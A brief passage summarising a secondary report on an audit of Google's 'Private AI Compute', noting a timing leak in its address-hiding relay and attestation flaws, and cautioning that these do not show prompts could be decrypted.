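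A secondary summary, OffSeq's *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'*, reports that the auditors found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' internet addresses. It also mentions attestation flaws that could allow attacks on the protocol or make the service unavailable. The summary does not link these flaws to the theft of a particular key, so they are not evidence that an attacker could decrypt prompts.
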